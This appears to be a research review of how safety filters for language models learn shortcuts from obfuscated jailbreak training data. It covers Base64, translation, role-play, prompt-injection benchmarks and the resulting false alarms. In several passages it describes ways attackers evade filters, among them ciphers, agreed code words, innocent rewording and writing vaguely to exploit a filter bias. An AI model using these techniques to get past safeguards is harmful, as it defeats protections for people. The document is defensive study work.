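*CARES* (2025), a safety benchmark for medical language models, has a language model disguise prompts by replacing at least half of the important words with unrelated harmless ones. It uses the same instructions for harmful and harmless prompts to prevent differences between the two. But a language model may still treat dangerous requests differently, for instance by softening them or refusing to rewrite them. Programs such as a Base64 encoder avoid this problem because they apply the same rule to every prompt.

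HaloGuard's translation process shows how such differences arise. In English, there are 0.97 harmful prompts for each harmless prompt close to a policy boundary, but in Chinese, Japanese and Korean combined, there are only 0.47. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the remaining imbalance within languages to the translators' refusals alone. However, the translators refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts, which would leave 0.80 to 0.95 harmful prompts for each harmless one if the classes started out equal. Other steps, perhaps later checks or limits on sampling, must have added to the imbalance.

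Refusals probably also change which harmful prompts remain. Suppose 200 of 1,000 harmful prompts are blatant, and a translator refuses 80% of those and 5% of the other 800. The overall refusal rate is 20%, but only 40 of the remaining 800 prompts are blatant. The filter is then trained on few blatant prompts in that language, and adding mild ones to restore the total count wouldn't help.

The next check applies only to translations of harmful prompts. A second model rejects any that soften the request, hedge it or reduce it to a summary. HaloGuard's developers don't check harmless translations because a softened harmless request is still harmless. The label does stay correct, but checking only one class may create a difference in style between the two. If 10% of translations in each class are vague, and the check removes all the vague harmful ones, every remaining vague translation is harmless.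 A filter could then learn to treat vagueness as a sign of harmlessness, and an attacker could exploit this by writing vaguely.

The developers turned off the check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba after it rejected 29 of 30 accurate Amharic translations in a trial. In those languages the check can't create a difference in style, but softened requests may remain in the data with a harmful label.

In another check, a language model compares HaloGuard's records with the written policies and rewrites those that have drifted from them, but it skips batches with encoded text because it can't decode it. Wrong labels are therefore more likely to survive among encoded prompts. If most of these errors are prompts labelled "harmless" that ask for dangerous instructions, the filter may learn to be more lenient towards encoded requests. Checking each prompt in plain text before encoding it would avoid this.

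These asymmetries can be much smaller than the original shortcut. A likelihood ratio of 0.8 changes the odds of harm by a fifth, while one-sided Base64 changed them by a factor of 100. But a check that removes a style from only one class can create an extreme ratio, even if the style is rare. A simple precaution is to discard both halves of an intent pair whenever either half fails a check, which keeps the classes equal in size and topic.

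### Premise 5: new disguises resemble old ones

For a disguise s that never appears in the training data, P(s | harmful) and P(s | harmless) are both zero, so their ratio is undefined. Balanced training data therefore don't determine how the filter will treat a new disguise.

Two filters trained on matched Base64 and hexadecimal prompts could both learn to decode those formats, but one might pass anything it can't read while the other blocks it. Neither would make errors on the training data, and both would have the same training penalty. If people then started using a new cipher that neither filter could read, the first would miss every attack written in it and the second would block every harmless prompt written in it.

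A filter can face a new combination of disguises even if it has seen each one in training. HaloGuard's developers translate ordinary prompts and their twins, but not the English prompts with attack-pattern overlays. Apart from some translated handwritten examples, the filter therefore sees no jailbreaks in training that combine role-play with Hindi. Such prompts are scarce in both classes, so this is a gap in coverage rather than a shortcut, and checking that the classes have equal counts would not reveal it.

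A filter trained on harmful and harmless prompts in many disguises may learn to ignore disguises in general, so that a new one affects its decisions less. This is a prediction that a developer can test only by applying held-out obfuscations to both harmful and harmless prompts. Attackers also adapt to defences. *When Benchmarks Lie* cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who bypassed twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks.

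A developer can add new disguises to the training data as attackers invent them. Since red-teaming mainly produces harmful examples, each update also needs new harmless prompts in the same disguises, or it will bring the shortcut back.

### Methods that relax a premise

Three other methods avoid some of the work of matching, but each has its own requirements.

| Method | What it makes unnecessary | What it needs |
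|---|---|---|
| Reweighting groups | Obfuscating more prompts | Examples of both labels in every disguise |
| Penalising dependence on style | Equal rates | Plain and disguised versions of the same prompts |
| Decoding first | A filter that can read encodings | A way to recognise and reverse each encoding |

Reweighting changes how much each training prompt counts. In the original lopsided dataset, each of the 60 encoded harmless prompts could count 100 times and each of the 9,940 plain ones about 0.4 times. The weighted totals would be 6,000 and 4,000, as in the matched set. But the filter would still see only 60 different encoded harmless prompts, and it could memorise them. The 10,000 weighted harmless prompts would be equivalent to only about 166 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights).

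*When Benchmarks Lie* describes two more elaborate versions. Group DRO (Sagawa et al., 2020) trains a model to minimise the penalty on whichever predefined group has the highest, so a developer would have to record which prompts are encoded. Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) trains a model once, then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. In the cake example, these would include the 60 encoded harmless prompts, so the method could find the neglected group without labels showing which prompts are in Base64. It would fail if the first model had memorised those 60 prompts.

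Neither method can supply missing examples. Eleven datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* have only one label, so no weights could balance the two classes within them. This may help explain why the study's simpler reweighting schemes lowered accuracy on new datasets by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points.

The second method penalises a filter for scoring two versions of the same prompt differently. If f(x) is the score of a plain prompt and f(x′) the score of its disguised version, the training penalty for the pair could be

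cross-entropy + λ × (f(x) − f(x′))²

where λ sets the importance of consistency. An encoded recipe with a score of 0.67 and a plain version with a score of 0.02 would add about 0.42λ. The penalty applies directly to a change of style, so the disguised versions need not be equally common in both classes.

Matching still requires a filter that can decode the obfuscated prompts. A filter that can't decode Base64 has to give all encoded prompts the same score. If it classifies plain prompts perfectly, with scores of 0 and 1, and harmful and harmless prompts are equally common, the average squared difference between its scores for the plain and encoded versions of a prompt is at least 0.25. The filter can reduce this difference only by making its scores for plain prompts less accurate.

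*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chat models rather than filters. A frozen copy of the model receives a plain harmful request, while the copy being trained answers the same request inside a jailbreak. Training adjusts the second copy according to how likely the frozen copy would have been to write each token of that answer. The trained model resisted about 99% of attacks from another model that had learned to attack it. The comparison with an older method is unclear, because the abstract gives 87% as that method's success rate, while the introduction gives 87% as the attacker's success rate.

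All 100 training pairs in the jailbreak experiment used harmful requests. The frozen copy normally refuses the plain requests, so the model in training could satisfy the objective by refusing everything that looks like a jailbreak. Consistency training can therefore cause the same problem as one-sided obfuscation unless it includes harmless pairs.

A related approach trains a network to hide a prompt's style or source from a second classifier. It needs no pairs, but it can reduce accuracy. In the lopsided dataset, 99% of encoded prompts and 29% of plain ones are harmful, so a perfect filter would flag them at those rates. Forcing the two rates to be equal would make the filter wrong more often. *When Benchmarks Lie* used this approach to hide prompts' sources, and accuracy on new datasets rose by only 0.4 points overall, with large gains on some datasets and losses on others.

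The most direct method is to decode prompts before the filter sees them. Once an encoded recipe is back in plain text, the encoding can't affect its score. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for three disguises. It tries to decode the prompt as Base64, then checks whether the prompt is in Zulu. If so, it translates the prompt. Otherwise, it tries every possible letter shift until the result looks like English. Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on jailbreaks, then judges the text.

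The full system caught 98.7% of harmful Base64 prompts, compared with 2.6% for the original Llama Guard. Across ten kinds of jailbreak, decoding alone raised detection from 57.7% to 76.2%, fine-tuning alone raised it to 92.3%, and the two together raised it to 94.1%.

The result for fine-tuning alone is surprising. Base64, Zulu and letter shifts made up three of the ten kinds of attack, and even if the fine-tuned filter caught every other attack, it must have caught at least 74% of these without a decoder. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it only on jailbreaks labelled unsafe, so it may have learned to flag unusual formats. Its false-alarm rate of 1.1% doesn't show whether it did, because that rate was measured on 2,000 harmless prompts in plain English. They acknowledge that they did not test harmless encoded or foreign-language prompts, or disguises the decoder doesn't support. Decoding doesn't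 help with role-play, because the request is already in plain language.

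## What happened when matched controls were tried

No published study seems to have compared a filter trained with one-sided obfuscation to one trained with matched obfuscation under otherwise equal conditions. HaloGuard's developers tried both approaches for languages but published measurements only for the balanced version. Prompt injection researchers have more carefully measured the effect of adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks, though these prompts mostly share the attacks' words and topics rather than their obfuscation.

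### The experiment that would isolate the effect

A developer could run the missing experiment with the 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts from the cake example. Three copies of a model would train on the same requests and labels, and only the encoding would differ.

| Training set | Harmful prompts in Base64 | Harmless prompts in Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 6,000 | 0 |
| Matched at 60% | 6,000 | 6,000 |
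| Matched at 30% | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The set matched at 60% has twice as many encoded prompts as the one-sided set, so a filter trained on it could improve just from the extra exposure to Base64. The set matched at 30% removes this advantage, although it also has fewer encoded attacks. If both matched filters did better than the one-sided filter, the extra exposure could not be the whole explanation.

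Each filter would then be tested on the same requests in plain text, in Base64 and in an obfuscation not used in training, giving three miss rates and three false-alarm rates per filter. If the one-sided filter has learned a shortcut, it should flag many more of the encoded harmless prompts than the matched filters do.

Fewer false alarms alone would not show that matching worked, because a filter can also reduce them by flagging fewer encoded prompts, harmful or harmless. Suppose the one-sided filter flags 95% of encoded harmful prompts and 90% of encoded harmless ones, while a matched filter flags 50% and 45%. False alarms have halved, but the gap between the two rates is still only 5 points. Zhang and colleagues use the same gap, measured in refusal rates, as their main measure of how well a model's refusals track harm. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of their encoded harmless requests, so its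 gap on encoded text could not exceed one point, however many harmful requests it refused.

Their design also separates the effect of an encoding from the effect of the text around it. Attackers often put encoded text inside a template that explains the encoding, and a model may react to the template. Zhang and colleagues therefore test each request in plain text, in encoded form inside the template, and in plain text inside the same template. Without that last version, they would attribute the template's effects to the encoding.

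The developer would also have to train each filter several times. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa, a small pretrained language model, five times on the same data with different random seeds. The best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five runs.

WildJailbreak already contains suitable data for role-play and similar tactics. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, the dataset's developers included disguised harmless prompts because a model trained only on disguised attacks might refuse too much. Replacing the roughly 80,000 disguised harmless prompts with plain ones would produce a one-sided training set. However, the developers paired the prompts with answers to train chat models, and refusal rates from such models would not directly show what a filter learns from the same prompts.

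### Earlier experiments in other fields

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) came close to the missing experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, using a filter for toxic comments. In their data from Wikipedia discussion pages, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the filter gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing the word. The researchers added non-toxic passages from Wikipedia articles until comments with each identity term were about as likely to be toxic as other comments of similar length. For comparison, they trained another filter with the same amount of extra text, chosen at random.

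The measure of bias was the sum of the gaps between each identity term's false-alarm rate and the overall rate. Balancing lowered this total from 74.1 to 52.9, which left about 70% of the disparity. The random text raised it slightly, to 77.7, so the improvement came from the balance and not just from extra harmless text.

In malware detection, the nearest equivalent of obfuscation is packing. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which then unpacks itself when it runs. Malware writers use packers to hide their code, and legitimate companies use them to save space or deter copying. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) studied 392,168 programs in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*. They found that a classifier could learn to treat packing as a sign of malware if its training data had too few packed harmless programs. Including packed harmless programs reduced false alarms, but the classifiers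 still generalised poorly to packers not in the training data.

Intent pairs have a similar limit. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2022) sorted label-changing edits by kind, such as adding a negation or changing a quantity. Training a model on one kind of edit could make it worse at detecting other kinds, and could even strengthen shortcuts already in the data. A developer who writes all the harmless twins in the same way runs the same risk.

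### HaloGuard's languages

HaloGuard's developers found early on that their filter missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. An early version trained on translations of only the harmful prompts classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with almost complete confidence.

According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, translating the matched harmless prompts as well as the harmful ones reduced the false alarms caused by script alone but did not eliminate them. The developers published no false-alarm rate for the version that translated only the harmful prompts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

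The final filters were tested on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark of about 29,000 prompts with answers in 17 languages. Much of it is translated from a single English collection, so the topics should be similar across languages.

| Languages | False alarms, 0.8B | Misses, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Misses, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
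| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

HaloGuard's developers label the results for Hindi and Thai "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but the benchmark has only one language from each group.

The paper compares the smaller model's rates with an English false-alarm rate of 4.3% and concludes that false alarms are far more common in every other language group. But the 4.3% comes from the seven English benchmarks, which contain different prompts from those used for the other languages. On PolyGuardPrompts, the same model flags 22.1% of harmless English prompts. The rates for Arabic and for the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group are less than a percentage point higher, and the rate for the other European languages is about six points lower.

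An unfamiliar script therefore doesn't seem to cause many extra false alarms in most of these languages. This is encouraging for the balanced design, but testing everyday sentences, like the one about the weather, would check for the original fault more directly.

The HaloGuard paper attributes the higher number of false alarms in Hindi and Thai to a shortage of harmful training prompts, which make up 28.7% of the data in Indic languages and 30.1% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 45.4% in English. But Chinese, Japanese and Korean have an even lower share, at 25.4%, and about a third as many false alarms.

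The imbalance also runs the wrong way for a language shortcut. A filter that used language as a cue would have been more lenient towards Hindi than towards English. (The published shares cover eight Indic languages together, so the balance for Hindi alone may differ.)

The filter may process Hindi and Thai less accurately. It misses more harmful prompts in these languages as well as flagging more harmless ones, whereas a filter that only treated the script as a sign of harm would miss fewer. But poor accuracy doesn't explain why the errors are so heavily skewed towards false alarms. Checks that the developers applied only to harmful translations may have contributed to this skew. The benchmark's Hindi and Thai prompts may also be hard for every filter, but *HaloGuard 1.0* gives only overall scores for the other filters.

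Translated harmless prompts also weakened the filter when the developers first combined all the languages without limits. These prompts grew to 65.6% of the data, and the filter caught fewer harmful prompts on English benchmarks. The developers then capped every language except English at eight prompts per subcategory.

The evidence on HaloGuard's other disguises is thinner. Its developers don't report training a version without the matched wrappers, or give a false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in any one of these disguises, such as Base64 or role-play. They do report that the 4B model has an F1 score of 96.2 on WildGuardTest, a benchmark that includes adversarial prompts, compared with 88.9 for the best of the other filters. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. But the developers also used 49,550 prompts from WildGuard's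 training data as models of style and as difficult examples, so some of the lead could come from training on similar prompts.

Benchmark label errors explain few of HaloGuard's false alarms in English. The developers reviewed 1,420 apparent errors against their own written policies and blamed the benchmark's label for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. After they corrected the labels, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 4.3% to 3.2%.

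HaloGuard's continuing training could bring back a shortcut. In weekly contests, people attack a system guarded by the filter, and the developers add successful attacks to the training data. Contestants must write in English but may use Base64, reversed text and other encodings. The published contest description mentions no harmless prompts in the same encodings. If the developers add none, each round slightly raises the share of encoded training prompts that are harmful.

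### Harmless prompts with attackers' words

Work on prompt injection provides more precise measurements, mostly for vocabulary. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, created NotInject, the benchmark of harmless prompts with trigger words. To find these words, they ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and selected those that ranked much higher among the injections. GPT-4o-mini and three human evaluators removed the irrelevant ones, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences with the rest. The 339 prompts are divided into equal thirds with one, two, and three trigger words.

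All four openly available injection filters that Li and Liu tested let through fewer than 60% of the NotInject prompts. ProtectAIv2 did best at 56.6%, and PromptGuard let through under 1%. These scores mean little without a miss rate, because a filter that never flags anything would let through every prompt. ProtectAIv2 caught only 8.7% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark, while PromptGuard caught all of them.

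Li and Liu then built InjecGuard, a filter later renamed PIGuard, in four steps:

1. They trained a filter on 61,089 harmless prompts and 15,666 injections.
2. They gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token such as "ignore" can't be an attack, so any token that the filter flagged revealed a bias.
3. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts that combined one, two or three of the flagged tokens.
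4. They added these prompts to the training data.

InjecGuard passed 87.3% of the NotInject prompts and caught 68.3% of the BIPIA injections. Its lead of about 31 points over ProtectAIv2 on NotInject doesn't isolate the effect of the 1,000 extra training prompts, because the two filters' training data also differ in other ways. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training prompts and the NotInject test from the same instructions, so InjecGuard may have learned to recognise that model's harmless sentences as well as to give less weight to trigger words.

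InjecGuard's training data also contain a small amount of one-sided obfuscation. Li and Liu noticed that some formats attackers often use, such as CSV files, were rare in their data. They generated more injections in 17 formats, including JSON, Base64 and translated text, but describe no matching harmless prompts. They added only 435 examples this way, but a rare cue can still predict the label very well. NotInject tests trigger words, so it would not reveal a bias against Base64.

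*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) puts trigger words into more realistic requests. Each prompt begins with a normal question for an assistant that specialises in a subject such as Python or films. The prompt then breaks the flow of the conversation and adds another instruction, which is harmful in some prompts and harmless in others. In the harmless prompts, the break contains trigger words from NotInject. For example, "Also, once that's obeyed" comes between a question about how Python functions work and a request for a demonstration.

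CaptureGuard is a filter trained on such prompts and on the public datasets used to train InjecGuard. It has three versions, for Python, films and stocks. On new prompts of the same kind, these versions flagged at most 2.05% of the harmless prompts and missed at most 0.15% of the attacks. On NotInject, CaptureGuard flagged 21% of the harmless prompts, compared with 13% for InjecGuard. It caught 54.8% of the BIPIA injections, compared with 68.3% for InjecGuard.

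CaptureGuard had trained on harmless prompts containing trigger words from NotInject, so unfamiliar words are unlikely to have caused the rise from 2% to 21%. The filter had probably learned to treat those words as harmless in the kind of prompt Kholkar and Ahuja generated, and this only partly carried over to other sentences.

*CAPTURE* also reports that InjecGuard's miss rate and false-alarm rate both exceed 98% in five of the six applications. A filter that is wrong about nearly every prompt is separating the two classes almost perfectly, so these results may come from someone mistakenly reading its labels the wrong way round.

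### Harmless prompts from other sources

Shire and Kim tested whether this kind of training carries over to harmless prompts from other sources. Their benchmark has 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble injections. They wrote 600 of them following a set of guidelines, with 75 in each of eight categories, including security education, role-play and technical documentation. They took the other 872 from three public datasets (LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant and Dolly), choosing them by topic without checking whether any filter flagged them.

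They trained DeBERTa and DistilBERT, another small language model, on 27,093 prompts. They then repeated the training with 419 additional hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that a filter could easily mistake for attacks. The added prompts resembled the 600 purpose-written test prompts, but none appeared in the test. The table shows the average of five training runs at a threshold of 0.5.

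| Test prompts | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, purpose-written | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| False alarms, public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The extra prompts almost eliminated false alarms on the purpose-written prompts. On prompts from the public collections, they made no measurable difference to DeBERTa's false alarm rate. DistilBERT's rate fell by seven points, but the change varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance (p = 0.13). A developer who tested only on prompts similar to the added ones would have concluded that the problem was solved.

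The number of hard negatives added did not seem to matter. Shire and Kim also tried 100, 200 and 300, and false alarms on the public collections did not fall steadily as the number rose. Changing the threshold could not have fixed the original filters either. DeBERTa gave about a third of the harmless prompts in the benchmark a score above 0.9. With the threshold set to keep its F1 score on ordinary test data at 0.95 or higher, its lowest possible false-alarm rate on the public collections averaged 22.6%.

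Shire and Kim looked for the cause of these remaining errors. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the prompts from the public collections that used explicit constructions such as "act as a", "imagine you are" or a command to run a script, and 24.7% of the others. The source of the prompts also mattered, even after they allowed for these constructions. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly. Its harmless training examples included paraphrased prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but none from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

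Format had a large effect too. Shire and Kim took 333 of their harmless prompts and wrapped them in JSON, padded them with other text, or added a prefix resembling a system prompt. DeBERTa flagged 81.1% of the altered prompts, compared with 38.3% of the full collection the originals came from. Some of the prefixes may have made a prompt look more like a real attack, so some of the additional flags may not be errors.

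In several respects, this is the best-controlled of the injection experiments. The compared filters differ only in the 419 additions, which enlarge the training data by about 1.5%, and each result comes from five runs. But the additions change topic and wording, and Shire and Kim did not test matched encodings. Their obfuscation test includes 405 disguised attacks but no disguised harmless prompts, so although DeBERTa caught 98.7% of the attacks, its false-alarm rate on disguised prompts is unknown.

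The result still suggests that matched obfuscation can fail if one generator writes all the harmless role-play prompts, because a filter may learn to pass that generator's role-play and keep flagging everyone else's. Base64 may carry over better, since the encoding works the same way whoever uses it, but the encoded requests can still differ from those of real users. Shire and Kim did not try hard negatives from the public collections, which might have worked better than the ones they wrote.

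### More disguises in training

Training a filter only on attacks can sharply raise detection but damage the filter in other ways. *Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers*, an undated post from the security company Zenity Labs, describes an experiment with the filter Prompt Guard 2, which had caught only about 30% of the attacks in a collection of more than 200,000. After Zenity Labs trained the filter to make its activations for the attacks it had missed more like those for the attacks it had caught, detection rose to 99.2%.

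The retrained filter began giving extremely high scores to harmless inputs from other datasets. It was still better than the other models in the comparison at ranking attacks above harmless inputs, so a higher threshold could prevent some of these false alarms. But when Zenity Labs allowed only 0.1% false alarms, ProtectAI's filter did better. The post does not describe a version trained on harmless inputs as well, so it covers only half of the comparison needed to isolate the effect of matching.

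Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained a series of Constitutional Classifiers, using more kinds of transformation each time to disguise the training prompts. They held the false-alarm limit fixed and measured how many attacks each classifier caught. Detection generally rose with the number of transformations.

This supports using varied disguises but gives little evidence on whether disguising the harmless prompts helps. Sharma and colleagues seem to have transformed both classes in every version, and they report no version that transformed only the harmful examples. They measured detection only on attacks. For their main evaluation, they set the false-alarm limits on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Neither is a set of encoded harmless prompts. A classifier that had learned to flag more kinds of unusual format could therefore catch more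 attacks and still stay within the limits.

Limits of this kind can also hide false alarms on particular subjects. The chemical-weapons classifiers, which seldom blocked ordinary traffic, flagged only 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of the harder ones in GPQA, a test written by scientists. Training on a long list of harmless chemistry topics didn't do enough to prevent false alarms on technical questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry, and larger classifiers did generally make fewer of them at the same level of detection.

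Another of their experiments may come closer to testing one-sided obfuscation, although they did not design it to do so. They removed all the synthetic examples generated from the list of harmless topics and kept a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the synthetic examples had improved robustness by more than 40%. If those examples contained all the transformed harmless prompts, removing them left a training set in which only harmful prompts were transformed.

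Detection could also have dropped because topics were missing or because there was less data. Sharma and colleagues found that removing even one of three groups of harmless topics made the classifiers worse, although the remaining groups would still have been obfuscated. So the choice of topics matters apart from the obfuscation. Keeping every harmless topic and removing only the obfuscation would show how much it adds.

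## Should obfuscation count as evidence of harm?

Obfuscating harmful and harmless training prompts at the same rate teaches a filter that an encoded prompt is no more likely to be harmful than a plain one. This is probably false on a real service, where few people encode harmless requests but attackers sometimes encode theirs, so a developer who matches the two classes seems to discard useful information. Its value depends on how rare attacks and harmless encoded prompts are.

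### A million prompts

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them are harmful. Attackers have encoded 60 of the 100, and 0.1% of the harmless prompts are encoded too. These numbers are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Plain | 40 | 998,900 | 0.004% |
| All prompts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |

Encoding is strong evidence of harm because it is 600 times more common among the harmful prompts, which raises the probability that an encoded prompt is harmful from 0.01% to 5.7%. But if a filter blocked every encoded prompt, about 94% of the prompts it blocked would be harmless, because harmless prompts are so much more numerous.

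Different encoding rates can reverse this result. If fewer than 60 harmless prompts a day were encoded, or about 0.006% of them, most encoded prompts would be harmful. The result also depends on the share of all prompts that are harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting harmful behaviour, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real use. If 80,000 of the million prompts were harmful and the encoding rates stayed the same, 98% of encoded prompts would be harmful.

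However, the 8% comes partly from research on toxic chat, and few people are likely to encode an insult. A weapons filter looks for something much rarer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of its traffic. *PreAct-Bench* calculates that even if 8% of queries were malicious, only 44% of flagged queries would be. A detector that catches 90% of malicious queries and flags 10% of the rest would give that result.

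### Rates in real traffic

Nobody seems to have published the share of ordinary prompts that are encoded. Collections of real attacks can't easily supply the corresponding share for harmful prompts either. *WildTeaming at Scale* gathered about 16,850 adversarial prompts from chat logs, but started from conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged. If that filter could read neither an encoded request nor its encoded answer, the conversation would probably be missing from the collection.

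Role-play is easier to measure, and its share of use varies widely between services. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) sorted ChatGPT messages by topic. Games and role-play made up 0.4% of them, according to United Nations University's summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) found that role-play made up 52% of open-model use on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers and other users access to hundreds of models.

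The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The OpenRouter study counts tokens, so long role-play sessions weigh more than short questions, and its role-play category includes adult material. The ChatGPT category leaves out much fiction. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyses Australian conversations from WildChat, gives writing fiction its own label, which makes up 8.5% of conversations.

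Giarrusso and colleagues analysed a red-teaming contest in which 51% of the adversarial dialogues used impersonation or fiction. Contestants may not behave like ordinary attackers, so any comparison based on this figure is rough. If 51 of the 100 harmful prompts used role-play, the likelihood ratio would be about 130 against ChatGPT's 0.4%, 6 against the Australian figure for fiction, and 1 against OpenRouter's 52%. Even at the highest ratio, about 99% of role-play prompts would be harmless. A developer who applied one service's ratio to another could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

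### The case for using it

The crude rule "block everything encoded" blocks about 17 harmless prompts for each attack it stops, so about 94% of its blocks are mistakes. But its false-alarm rate is low, since it blocks only 0.1% of all harmless prompts. If a filter blocked 1% of them, more than 99% of its blocks on such traffic would be mistakes. A developer who wants to keep people from building chemical weapons could reasonably accept the crude rule's false alarms.

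Elaborate disguises also tend to make the model's answers worse, which gives honest users a practical reason to avoid them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A penalty on obfuscation may help even if attackers respond by giving up ciphers, because a filter can read a plain request more easily.

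Detecting encoded text also takes very little compute. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses only the average number of characters per token. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Developers build its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur together most often in ordinary text, so common words end up as single tokens, but a cipher breaks into short fragments. In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English, or about 4.8 characters per token. Shifting each letter three places along the alphabet increases this to 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token.

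Zychlinski and Kainan took 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: Base64, binary, a letter shift, reversed text, and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. For four widely used tokenizers, the best cutoff was between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token. Treating everything below the cutoff as encoded was 99.7% to 99.9% accurate. The method works on fragments as short as about three tokens, so it can also find an encoded passage inside ordinary text.

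The method detects encoded prompts regardless of whether they are harmful, so it would flag an encoded cake recipe. The prompts came from ordinary collections, including one about the video game Dota 2 and another about science, and their encoded versions count as hits.

The method's accuracy is also less impressive when encoded prompts are rare. When Zychlinski and Kainan tested each of four encodings against an equal number of plain prompts, accuracy with GPT-4o's tokenizer was 99.6% every time. Because the four results were identical, nearly all the errors were probably plain prompts mistaken for encoded ones, which would mean the method misjudged about 0.8% of plain prompts. In the million-prompt example, it would then flag about 8,000 plain prompts along with the 1,060 encoded ones, and only 0.7% of flagged prompts would be harmful, instead of 5.7%.

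Anthropic blocks attempts to set up a code with the model because a code can disable a safeguard. In Sharma and colleagues' system, a second filter sees only the model's answer, so it can miss harmful content written in a code the user and model have agreed on. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe attackers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The policy can therefore forbid setting up such codes even if most people who do it are harmless.

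This argument doesn't cover every encoding, because Base64 and many other disguises can be understood without the prompt, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out. The argument is also weaker for a filter that reads the answer together with the prompt. If the filter can follow the code, there is less reason to ban codes altogether. When the team replaced the two separate filters with one of this kind, red-teamers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 before. The counts are small, but the rate fell by about half.

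### The case for neutrality

People use ciphers and encodings for harmless reasons, as when programmers paste encoded data or puzzle fans send ciphers to solve. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of defences for language-model applications, lists some harmless borderline prompts. In one, a pupil asks how to encode "wizard" by shifting each letter 13 places, and another asks the model to convert "BINGO" to Base64. Both are in plain English, so a filter based on characters per token would probably let them through, but one that had learned to block talk of ciphers might block them.

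A style penalty also affects some groups more than others. Few people send encoded prompts, but many more write in a language that a filter might penalize. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a comparison of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster of conversations in Pakistan, at 7.2%. Suppose that 5% of attackers translate their requests into Urdu and 0.5% of harmless prompts are in Urdu (again, invented rates). Urdu would have a likelihood ratio of 10, and a penalty would place about 5,000 harmless prompts a day under extra suspicion, along with five attacks. People can't easily avoid a language penalty by changing their style, and speakers of some languages already face more false alarms, as Hindi and Thai speakers do with HaloGuard.

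The technical difficulties affect the same people. Zychlinski and Kainan's method becomes much less reliable when the ordinary text includes Chinese or Arabic. They propose adding the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which usually needs more than one token for each Chinese or Arabic character, which shows that the text is in another script. This separates ordinary Chinese from encoded English, but they did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

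Attackers, however, can drop any style that a filter penalises. The prompts collected for *WildTeaming at Scale* contain 5,688 distinct clusters of tactics, and an average prompt uses about six tactics. In Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming programme, participants tried encodings and role-play, but the most successful participants mainly reworded dangerous requests to sound innocent or got the model to write very long answers. Both methods also exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading. In the contest that Giarrusso and colleagues analysed, encoding had the lowest success rate of any family of attacks (9.4%, compared with 17.2% for the highest), so penalising it may mostly stop attacks that would have failed anyway.

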